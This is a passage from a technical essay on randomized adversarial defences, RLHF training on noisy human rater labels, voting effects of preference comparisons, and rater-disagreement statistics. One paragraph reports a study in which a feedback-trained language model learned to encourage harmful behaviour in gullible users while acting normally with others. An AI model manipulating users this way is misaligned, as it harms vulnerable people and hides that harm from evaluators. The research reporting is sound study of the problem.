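All these figures give the attacker one attempt per input. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider somebody who can submit the same input again and needs to succeed only once, such as a spammer resending a message. If a classifier is right with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it is right N times in a row is p^N. An input that fools it 10% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability

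1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

After 44 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99%. The attacker only needs a way to see the verdicts, not a gradient or a new idea. In the machine-parts example, a good part shifted to +1 has a 50% chance of getting a wrong verdict on the first attempt and an 87.5% chance of getting at least one in three attempts.

A defender can prevent this by choosing the random numbers once and using them for every query. Average accuracy on the first attempt is the same, but sending the same input again gives the same answer. Lucas and colleagues compared fixed and fresh noise in randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Fresh noise was less robust against an attacker who kept retrying, even with the usual 100 copies per vote.

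They also checked whether fixing the noise made the defence easier to attack with gradients. Randomized smoothing was equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once the vote used about five copies, and a defence based on another kind of image model also showed almost no difference. But diffusion purification had 88% accuracy with fresh noise and only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns were as good as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step, which needs no randomness. The 21 points gained by using fresh noise instead of a single pattern may reflect real protection, or may only mean that a changing target makes the attack harder to compute.

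### Replacing random choice with a fixed vote

Voting can do better than random choice. Suppose a defence has three classifiers and no altered image fools more than one of them. If the defence picks one at random, the attacker has a one-in-three chance of success, and retrying raises that chance. A majority vote is always right, because the other two classifiers outvote the one that was fooled.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. The defender makes many random draws in advance and answers every query by majority vote over those same draws. If the attacker's best altered version of an image fools the random defence 30% of the time, the vote will almost certainly get that image right. If it fools the defence 60% of the time, the vote will almost certainly get it wrong every time. With enough draws, the vote fails on few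 images beyond those where the attacker could already fool the random defence about half the time or more.

The guarantee is loose. If the attacker fools the random defence 10% of the time on average, and an image counts as lost in the theorem when the attack succeeds on it at least 40% of the time, the fixed vote could fail on up to about 25% of images. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of altered images the attacker can choose from, but for a CIFAR-10 image under the usual limit of 8 colour steps, the formula still gives tens of millions of draws.

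Far fewer classifiers seem to be enough in practice. Ahmadi and colleagues started from a defence that replaces some of a network's filters with random ones. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a majority vote. The vote's accuracy under PGD was 63.0%, against 62.5% for the original defence with 30 fresh draws of filters per vote. Under AutoAttack the figures were 67.0% and 65.9%. Part of the improvement may come from training each network with the filters it would use. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so the higher accuracies under it suggest that the attacks were not at full strength and that both defences are weaker than they look.

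### Two conditions for raters

A developer who sends each response to a randomly chosen rater has built something like a randomized ensemble. This protects the training signal only if few responses can fool most of the raters at once, and the raters should also be about equally hard to fool. Even if an exploit found on one rater fails on the others, a different exploit may work on all of them, as happened with the three classifiers.

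Random choice also protects only if the process that produces the responses can't retry without penalty. Suppose a developer samples ten responses that contain the same exploit, shows each to a different random rater and keeps any that the rater approves. An exploit that works on only one rater in ten would then get through about 65% of the time.

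## Why training on rater labels optimizes the average rater

Different raters score different responses during training, and each score reflects one rater's tastes and off days. But if the developer picks raters at random, many small training steps together push the policy towards what raters approve of on average.

### One random rater per response

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that the policy answers a prompt with response y, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model. The policy's average approval is

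J(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ} E_r [ s_r(y) ]

where s_r(y) is rater r's score, and the inner average covers both the choice of rater and the noise. Changing θ changes how likely each response is, but not what raters think of it. Since ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y), the gradient of average approval is

∇J(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ} E_r [ s_r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

The term ∇ log π_θ(y) is the direction to move θ to make y more likely, and the developer can compute it from the model alone. To estimate ∇J, the developer samples one response, shows it to one random rater and multiplies the rater's score by that direction. A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates average out to exactly ∇J, so one label per response gives an unbiased estimate. Ten labels per response would make the estimates less noisy without changing their average.

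Averaging over raters removes h_r and e from the score and leaves q + c, the sum of quality and shared error. Training on one random rater at a time therefore raises that sum.

In the tax example, suppose the policy gives the curt and the confident answer equally often, and θ is a single number, the log-odds of the confident one. The direction is then +0.5 for the confident answer and −0.5 for the curt one. Multiplying the direction by the scores in the earlier table gives six equally likely steps, which are +4.5, +3 and +4.5 for the confident answer and −3.5, −4.5 and −2.5 for the curt one. Half of the steps make the confident answer, which is wrong, less likely, but the average step is +0.25, so the policy drifts towards it. Subtracting the overall mean score of 7.5 first leaves the average at +0.25 and shrinks the steps to between −0.75 and +1.25. GRPO subtracts the group's mean for this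 purpose.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) computes the gradient of an average in the same way, by averaging gradients. Training on rater labels is in effect an averaging attack with one sample per step, though nobody designed it as one. One sample per step is often enough, as it was for the attacks that didn't use EOT.

The company Cursor trains part of its code editor in almost exactly this way. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

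0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show the suggestion only if p is above 25%. Each suggestion gets a single verdict from a single user, who may be in a hurry or have odd habits, but Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Noise still has a cost. Cursor found that the same kind of training for its coding agent, Composer, needed large batches of data before it made progress.

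The average is over labels, not people, so a rater who labels more has more influence. If Ben did half the labelling and Ana and Chloe a quarter each, the curt answer would average 7.5 and the confident one 7.25, ignoring noise, and training would favour the curt, correct answer. The derivation also assumes that the choice of rater does not depend on the response. If long answers went to a more lenient team, the policy would learn to write long answers.

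### Random flips weaken a preference but keep its direction

Suppose each label flips with probability f, whatever the response. If a share p of raters truly prefer the first of two responses, the share of labels in its favour is

(1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p

At f = 0.25, a 70% preference appears as 60%, a 90% preference appears as 70%, and an even split stays even. As long as f is below one half, ranking the responses by votes gives the same order as ranking them by true support.

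The developer pays for the flips in labels. They shrink the distance from an even split by a factor of 1 − 2f, so the number of labels needed to detect a preference grows by about 1/(1 − 2f)², which is 4 at f = 0.25. To put a 70% preference two standard errors above an even split takes 21 clean labels. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it takes 96. (The ratio is slightly above four because votes close to an even split also vary a little more.)

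*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) uses a more general formula for labels that mark a response as right or wrong. If a wrong response passes with probability ρ⁺ and a right one fails with probability ρ⁻, a true success rate of p appears as ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p. Higher true success rates still appear higher if ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ add up to less than one and are the same for every response.

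The answer with the highest average approval may not be the one that deserves the most approval. Suppose one answer deserves 70% approval and gets it. Another deserves 60%, but it sounds so confident that half of the raters who should reject it approve it, so it gets 80% and wins. These wrong labels depend on the response, so they are part of the error that raters share, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong ranking more certain. The argument that training optimizes the average rater also assumes that labeling errors are new each time. A wrong label that training reuses is a fixed error, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of fixed errors.

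### Smaller rewards and the pull towards the starting model

When a developer fits a reward model to the labels, a 70% preference becomes a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same preference seen as 60% becomes a gap of 0.41. What this does to the policy follows from a formula that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of weight λ:

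π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/λ )

Here π₀ is the starting policy. Only the ratio of r to λ matters, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. If the starting policy gives two responses equally often and λ is 0.5, training on clean labels raises the probability of the preferred response to 84%. With flipped labels it reaches only 69%, and halving λ brings it back to about 84%.

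*The Sign Estimator* (2025) proves that rescaling utilities that are linear in a response's features does not change the set of policies that training can reach over all penalty strengths. Flips are not quite a rescaling, because they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With f = 0.25, no response can win more than 75% of its comparisons with another, so no pair can have a fitted gap above ln 3 (about 1.1). A gap of one point shrinks to 0.47 and a gap of four points to 1.05. The best responses therefore lose most of their lead over the merely good ones, and no single change to the penalty strength λ restores all the gaps.

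Normalizing the rewards undoes a uniform shrinkage. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same training signal as 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Normalizing does not undo random flips drawn independently for each right-or-wrong label, because these also add to the standard deviation. If 90% of the policy's responses are right, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the expected difference between right and wrong responses and raises the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.46, so the normalized signal falls to about a third. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training with such flips settles at a lower success rate.

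They also tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by flipping correct rewards at known rates. One small model, trained without dividing by the standard deviation, reached 74.3% accuracy with clean rewards and 65.9% when 20% of wrong answers passed and 30% of right answers failed. Correcting for the known flip rates raised this to 70.6%. The correction subtracts a constant, which the group's mean cancels, and divides by 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it only doubles the reward relative to the KL penalty. The gain therefore fits the idea that noise had strengthened the pull towards the starting model. Full GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so the correction should change nothing there, and at a lower noise level accuracy was 75.7% without it and 75.4% with it.

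This argument does not explain why a second model did better with corrected noisy rewards (68.5%) than with clean ones (65.7%). *VIMPO* (2026) reports another test with a quarter of the rewards flipped, in which accuracy fell with both GRPO and the paper's own method.

### Comparisons average votes, not values

If raters give scores, training optimizes the mean score. Most reward models learn from comparisons instead, and a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much.

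Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when developers pool comparisons from people who differ. It ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen competitor. The reason is simple. If a response wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates of every response z are equal:

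Borda(z) = E_w [ σ( r(z) − r(w) ) ]

where w is a random competitor and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley-Terry formula. The right-hand side rises with r(z), so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry found it again independently.

The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models must score millions of responses with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can sometimes rank one response below another even though every rater prefers the first.

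A Borda count can favour a response that is worse on average. In this example, raters always choose the response they value more:

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | B |
| **All** | **0.6** | **0.94** | **A, by 60 to 40** |

Each vote counts the same, although the majority barely cares and the minority cares a great deal. Even with more raters, the reward model would still score A 0.41 higher.

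Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. These users' votes train the chatbot to leave the grant out, though the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. But the researchers also point out that a system that gave full weight to the strongest preferences could serve a few people with extreme views.

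Inconsistent raters can improve the result. Suppose a rater who values one response d more than another picks it with probability σ(βd), where β is the raters' reliability. At β = 10, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, because they value the two responses almost equally, while the minority almost always picks B. A then gets 44% of the votes and B rightly wins. A wins only if β is above about 16. This kind of inconsistency helps because raters waver more when their preference is weak, so the vote shares reflect the strength of preferences. Random flips at a fixed rate don't add this information. Flipping a quarter of the votes in the table would still leave A ahead, by 55 to 45.

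Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that votes give the same order as mean values if the differences between people have the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. This fails when some responses divide people and others don't. They tested a case with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everybody values response a at a if it is below 0.8. Above 0.8, half the raters value it at 2a and the other half at zero, so its mean value is still a. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the divisive response 0.9 level with the uncontroversial response 0.4.

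The Borda count also depends on what else is in the comparison. Add to the table a response C, a paraphrase of B that everybody finds slightly worse than B. The majority now ranks A first, then B, then C, and the minority ranks B first, then C, then A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind. In language-model training, the policy itself often supplies the competitors, and as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, the policy changes while developers collect data. (Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which amounts to another voting rule again.)

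Optimization also removes most of the disagreement. A model that only imitated the votes in the table would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, as if it obeyed a randomly chosen rater each time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that under simplifying assumptions, a model fitted to pooled votes affects people's average welfare as a randomly chosen rater's decisions would. But reinforcement learning then maximizes the fitted score. With λ = 0.1 and equal starting odds of A and B, the policy gives A 98% of the time rather than 60%.

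### How much average value can votes lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value that training achieves. In the table it is 0.94/0.6, or about 1.57. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that raters choose with reliability β, as above. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

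(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This limit is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 5 at β = 10. For large β, standard RLHF without a KL penalty can do at least about twice as badly as the limit. With a constraint on KL divergence, its worst case grows exponentially with β.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model tends to write. If the two match, RLHF with capped rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. So a developer can avoid the worst losses by having raters compare the starting model's own responses, even if the raters disagree.

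These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees. It tested Nash learning, which skips the reward score and looks for a policy whose responses raters prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for the whole population. For the worst-off group of coffee drinkers, its distortion averaged 1.28. A method that could serve each group differently reduced this to 1.08.

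Asking each rater for two comparisons could also help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, this is enough to identify the whole mix of rater types. A developer could then choose how much weight to give each type.

### Where the two cases match and where they differ

| Attack on a randomized defence | Training on rater labels |
|---|---|
| The attacker adjusts an input | Training adjusts the policy, and so its responses |
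| The defence draws a transformation or classifier | The developer draws a rater, whose verdict is also noisy |
| Output on one draw | One rater's label |
| Average output over all draws | Average approval, or the average vote |
| k draws per step | Often one label per response |
| Input that fools the average classifier | Exploit that raises average approval |
| Limit on the change to the input | KL penalty |

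A white-box attacker has the classifier's gradient, but nobody can compute how changing each word would change Chloe's score. The policy gradient differentiates only the policy and treats the rater's score as a number, so each label contains much less information than a gradient. In this respect, training is closer to a black-box attack. Training also needs new responses after each update, because the gradient estimate is unbiased only for responses from the current policy. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. A reward model reduces the need for new labels but introduces its own errors.

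A policy usually can't predict who will rate its response, just as an attacker can't predict a randomized defence's next draw, but the conversation sometimes contains clues about the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. In therapy-like chats, some users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave normally with everybody else. When such clues distinguish kinds of user, training optimizes a separate average for each kind.

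The same ability to tell people apart can serve them better. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equally common kinds of user, one valuing only the first of two responses and the other only the second. Any policy that cannot tell them apart satisfies half of the users on average, but telling them apart lets a policy satisfy everyone.

The third difference is how far a response may change. An altered picture of a cat must stay so close to the original that any other label is a mistake. A trained policy, however, may give an answer that shares no words with the old one, even with a KL penalty, whose weight the developer chooses. The new answer can get higher approval because it is more persuasive or because it is correct, and the developer can't tell which from the approval scores alone.

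## How often raters disagree, and why

Random noise weakens the training signal, while stable differences between raters affect what the average favours. Most datasets include only a figure for how often raters agreed, which doesn't separate the two. Researchers also measure agreement in several ways, so 66% in one paper and 0.27 in another may describe similar raters.

### Measures of agreement

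Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and a fourth rater, Dan, each choose between a long answer (L) and a short one (S) to ten questions. Three days later, Ana does the comparisons again. The choices are invented:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | S | S |
| Ana, again | L | L | L | L | L | S | L | L | S | L |
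| Ben | L | L | L | L | L | L | S | S | L | S |
| Chloe | L | L | L | L | L | S | L | S | S | L |
| Dan | L | L | S | L | L | L | L | S | S | S |

Raw agreement, or how often two raters make the same choice, is 70% for Ana and Ben. Ana agrees with the majority of the other three raters 90% of the time, more often than with any one of them, because the majority vote removes some of their odd choices. Her repeat consistency, the share of her choices that she repeated, is 80%.

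Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. Ana chose the long answer 80% of the time and Ben 70%. If they had picked at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of questions. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most it could have been:

κ = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Many preference datasets record only whether the rater chose the first or the second response. If the responses are shown in random order and ties are not allowed, chance agreement is about 50%, so raters who agree 70% of the time have a kappa of 0.4.

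Two common variants of kappa are weighted kappa, for graded answers, and Fleiss' kappa, for more than two raters. The quadratic form of weighted kappa counts a two-step disagreement four times as heavily as a one-step disagreement.

### Figures for preference data

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites reports by Anthropic and NVIDIA that raters agreed with one another only 60 to 70% of the time, and estimates that noise corrupts 20 to 40% of public preference data. But low agreement does not by itself show noise. If 70% of people prefer one response, 30% prefer the other and nobody makes a mistake, two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

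For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues hired 16 of 34 candidate crowdworkers, keeping those who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time on a qualification test. Even then, a rater agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. That implies two raters would agree about 62% of the time, if all raters were equally reliable and every pair of responses were equally hard to judge.

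Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed the individual labels behind two larger datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if raters preferred different ones and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

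These percentages also depend on how many people rate each pair. If each rater independently chose the usual favourite 90% of the time, three raters would split on 27% of pairs and four on 34%.

There is much less evidence on whether raters agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. If every change were a reversal, random flips in both rounds at rates of about 15% and 29% would produce these figures. But participants could also answer "about the same", so some changes may have been to a tie. The 25% flip rate that Dubois and colleagues gave their simulated raters would by itself produce a repeat consistency of 62.5%, but Dubois and colleagues chose that rate for its effect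 on training and did not measure it from repeated labels.

AI judges are often more consistent than human raters. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) used them to compare research ideas on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. When the order of the ideas was reversed, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict at least 89.0% of the time on each criterion, and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80.3%. The two models also agreed with each other far more often than two people did.

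This table lists the main figures with what each one measures:

| Data | Task | Raters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Choose the better response | 16 in all | One rater against a majority of three others | 66% |
| MultiPref | Choose, and say how strongly | 4 per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Score each response from 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
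| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Compare research ideas, ties allowed | People | Raw agreement | 44% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | The same | Two AI judges | Raw agreement | 82% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Choose, and say how strongly | 10 in all | Repeat consistency | 58.6% or 73.9% |

### Slips, unclear questions, taste and skill

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and as signal if it comes from the nature of the task. For training, it also matters whether the disagreement would recur. A rater who misreads the guidelines the same way every day differs consistently from the others, while a rater with only a faint preference may choose differently each time.

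Slips are the most obvious source of fresh noise, but indecision can look similar. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the responses. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, but those who switched between the two responses at least twice disagreed more often. The raters who switched may have been careful people facing a close decision.

Raters who all pay attention can still disagree when a question is unclear. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Unclear criteria have a similar effect. *LMUnit* (2024) tested 15 experienced raters on 20 queries. With no set criteria, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.04, barely above chance. When they answered specific questions about each response,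 it was 0.52. Specific questions can also raise agreement by leaving raters less room to express their tastes.

To see how often taste is involved, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. These are the main ones:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
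| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and little from rater error. But nobody asked the raters to judge the same pairs again. If one response is much longer than the other, a preference about length is a plausible explanation for the choice even when a tired rater chose at random.

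The researchers also trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each response. These models were better than standard ones at telling pairs that divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed. Disagreement therefore depends partly on the responses. This could be because raters have different tastes, or because they waver more when two responses are close in quality.

Differences in raters' skill are hard to measure without knowing the right answers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared two groups of raters on 209 pairs of responses, including some on mathematics and logic. Trained, highly educated raters agreed with a GPT-4 judge 64% of the time, while raters hired from the general public agreed with it 44% of the time. The trained raters may have been more skilled, but they may also share some of GPT-4's mistakes.

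### Separating noise from stable difference

One way to tell carelessness from real disagreement is to look for groups whose members differ from everybody else in the same way. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that assumes each group, such as an age group, has one true label for every item. It also assumes that raters give their group's label when they pay attention and otherwise follow a personal habit, such as always answering "not offensive". The model estimates the groups' labels and each rater's reliability together.

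They tested the model on 500 simulated items with five labels each, from a pool of 150 raters in which a fifth belonged to a minority. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everybody. The comparison favoured the new model because the simulated raters behaved as it assumes. With five labels per item, the model recovered the minority's view 92% of the time when the minority made up 30% of the pool. With a minority of 10%, similar accuracy would take more than 15 labels per item.

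On real data, cleaning the labels this way helped classifiers predict how each group rated politeness, but it made no significant difference for offensiveness. The model also cannot account for differences within a group. If the groups are men and women, and Ben disagrees with the other men because he knows about tax, the model treats his disagreement as carelessness.

Repeated judgements provide more direct evidence. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which four raters judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same raters reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

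Chew and colleagues first treated the consensus label as the truth and estimated how much the log-odds of an error varied. The standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between trials. The variation between trials is only part of the noise, because the statistical method also assumes a random element in every label. That element has a variance of about 3.3 on this scale, compared with 0.7 for the three measured parts together. It includes both slips and any rater's stable reading of a particular item, and these estimates cannot separate the two.

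Chew and colleagues then took each rater's own later view as the truth. A typical rater rejected about 7% of their own earlier labels. This rate varied widely between raters, with a standard deviation of 1.19 in log-odds, but hardly varied between items. A rater one standard deviation below typical would reject about 2% of their labels, and a rater one above would reject about 21%. Four raters are too few to measure this spread well, and seeing the old explanations may have made the labels easier to accept. Chew and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement was stable, partly because some pairs of raters regularly accepted each other's answers, though they add that such a pair might only share a shortcut.

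Some questions have more than one good answer. For example, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, which the researchers take as evidence of several valid viewpoints.

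Chance alone would give nearly the same figure. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each verdict were random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, a response would win a majority 72% of the time, and at least two of the three responses would win one on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of real viewpoints, because they often refer to local culture or practical concerns. The result also shows a weakness of forced choices, since a rater who finds both responses acceptable must still pick one and may do so almost at random.

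### One rater, two scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference. They searched two datasets for cases in which the same person had scored nearly identical material twice, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent, but the similarity threshold was lower, and some of the paired requests differed in harm.

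On the PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of repeat ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The researchers also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person scored the same response twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to having no real preference and 14 to preferences that people made up on the spot. Because they selected only cases with differences this large, the sample does not show how common such changes are.

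The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing very inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If less consistent people are more lenient, their errors do not fully cancel out. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

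Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeat tests cannot detect raters who consistently misunderstand the question. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both can pass the tests.

### How much disagreement is noise?

In principle, repeated labels from enough raters answer this exactly. Let q_r be the chance that rater r picks the first of two responses, and q̄ its average over raters. One rater's two independent verdicts differ with probability 2q_r(1 − q_r), and the verdicts of two random raters differ with probability 2q̄(1 − q̄). Averaged over raters, the first is smaller than the second by twice the variance of q_r, which measures stable differences. So

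share due to fresh noise = (how often raters contradict themselves) / (how often they contradict each other)

Dividing the 26% of clear preferences that changed after three days by the 38% disagreement estimated for AlpacaFarm's raters would suggest that noise accounts for about two thirds of the disagreement. This estimate is unreliable because the two figures come from different people doing different tasks. Using the 41% of slight preferences that changed would put the share above 100%, which is impossible.

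Reliably separating random noise from stable differences between raters requires measuring how often the same raters disagree with each other and with themselves on the same pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people rarely rate the same output twice in the common preference datasets. The available evidence suggests that noise causes much of the disagreement over close comparisons, while stable differences probably matter more when preferences are clear or when raters have to explain themselves. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for the share of disagreement caused by noise in preference data generally.

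Even perfect data of this kind would not reveal errors that raters share, because agreement only compares raters with one another. In the tax example, Ana and Chloe preferred the wrong but confident answer, and Ben preferred the right one. Replacing Ben with somebody like Chloe would raise agreement to 100% and make the labels worse. Dubois and colleagues measured the bias of their simulated raters as the difference from a human majority, so the humans' bias is zero by definition. Finding a shared error requires a standard that doesn't come from those raters, such as an accountant's check of the tax answer.

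## How label noise produces overoptimization

Random errors by raters cancel out if a developer can average enough labels, which costs money. Experiments with AlpacaFarm, a simulator for learning from feedback, suggest that these errors can also cause overoptimization. Models trained on noisy labels got better and then worse as optimization continued, while models trained on the labels of one very consistent annotator did not get worse.

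### The AlpacaFarm experiment

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small language model, on 10,000 example answers. The model then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and the researchers collected three sets of labels for pairs like these. The first set came from crowdworkers. The second came from 13 simulated annotators, built from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model called Davinci003, with 25% of the choices flipped at random. The third came from a single GPT-4 prompt, with the model's randomness switched off.

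They trained reward models on these labels and optimized against them using best-of-n sampling, PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on the responses best-of-n selects. They measured quality by how often annotators preferred the resulting responses to those of Davinci003. Crowdworkers judged the models trained on human labels. The 13 simulated annotators, without the flips, judged the models trained on noisy simulated labels, and GPT-4 judged the models trained on its own labels.

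With both human labels and noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Best-of-n worked best at about n = 16, and PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. These results differed strongly from the human ones, and a developer who trusted them would have optimized for far too long.

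Dubois and colleagues suspected that the difference came from inconsistency. Their measure of variance is how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source of labels | Variance | Did the win rate fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

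The simulated sources differed much less in bias. The majority vote of the 13 annotators disagreed with the human majority 38% of the time without flips and 35% with them, compared with 33% for one of the best GPT-4 prompts.

To find out which kind of inconsistency mattered, the researchers added flips to the single GPT-4 prompt and removed them from the pool of 13, then ran best-of-n with each. Flips alone seemed to be enough to make the win rate fall. Variety alone was not, although the fall was largest with both. They also tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels. Overoptimization grew roughly in step with the flip rate, and 25% was the lowest rate that produced it. (Coste and colleagues later used the same rate in their work on groups of reward models.)

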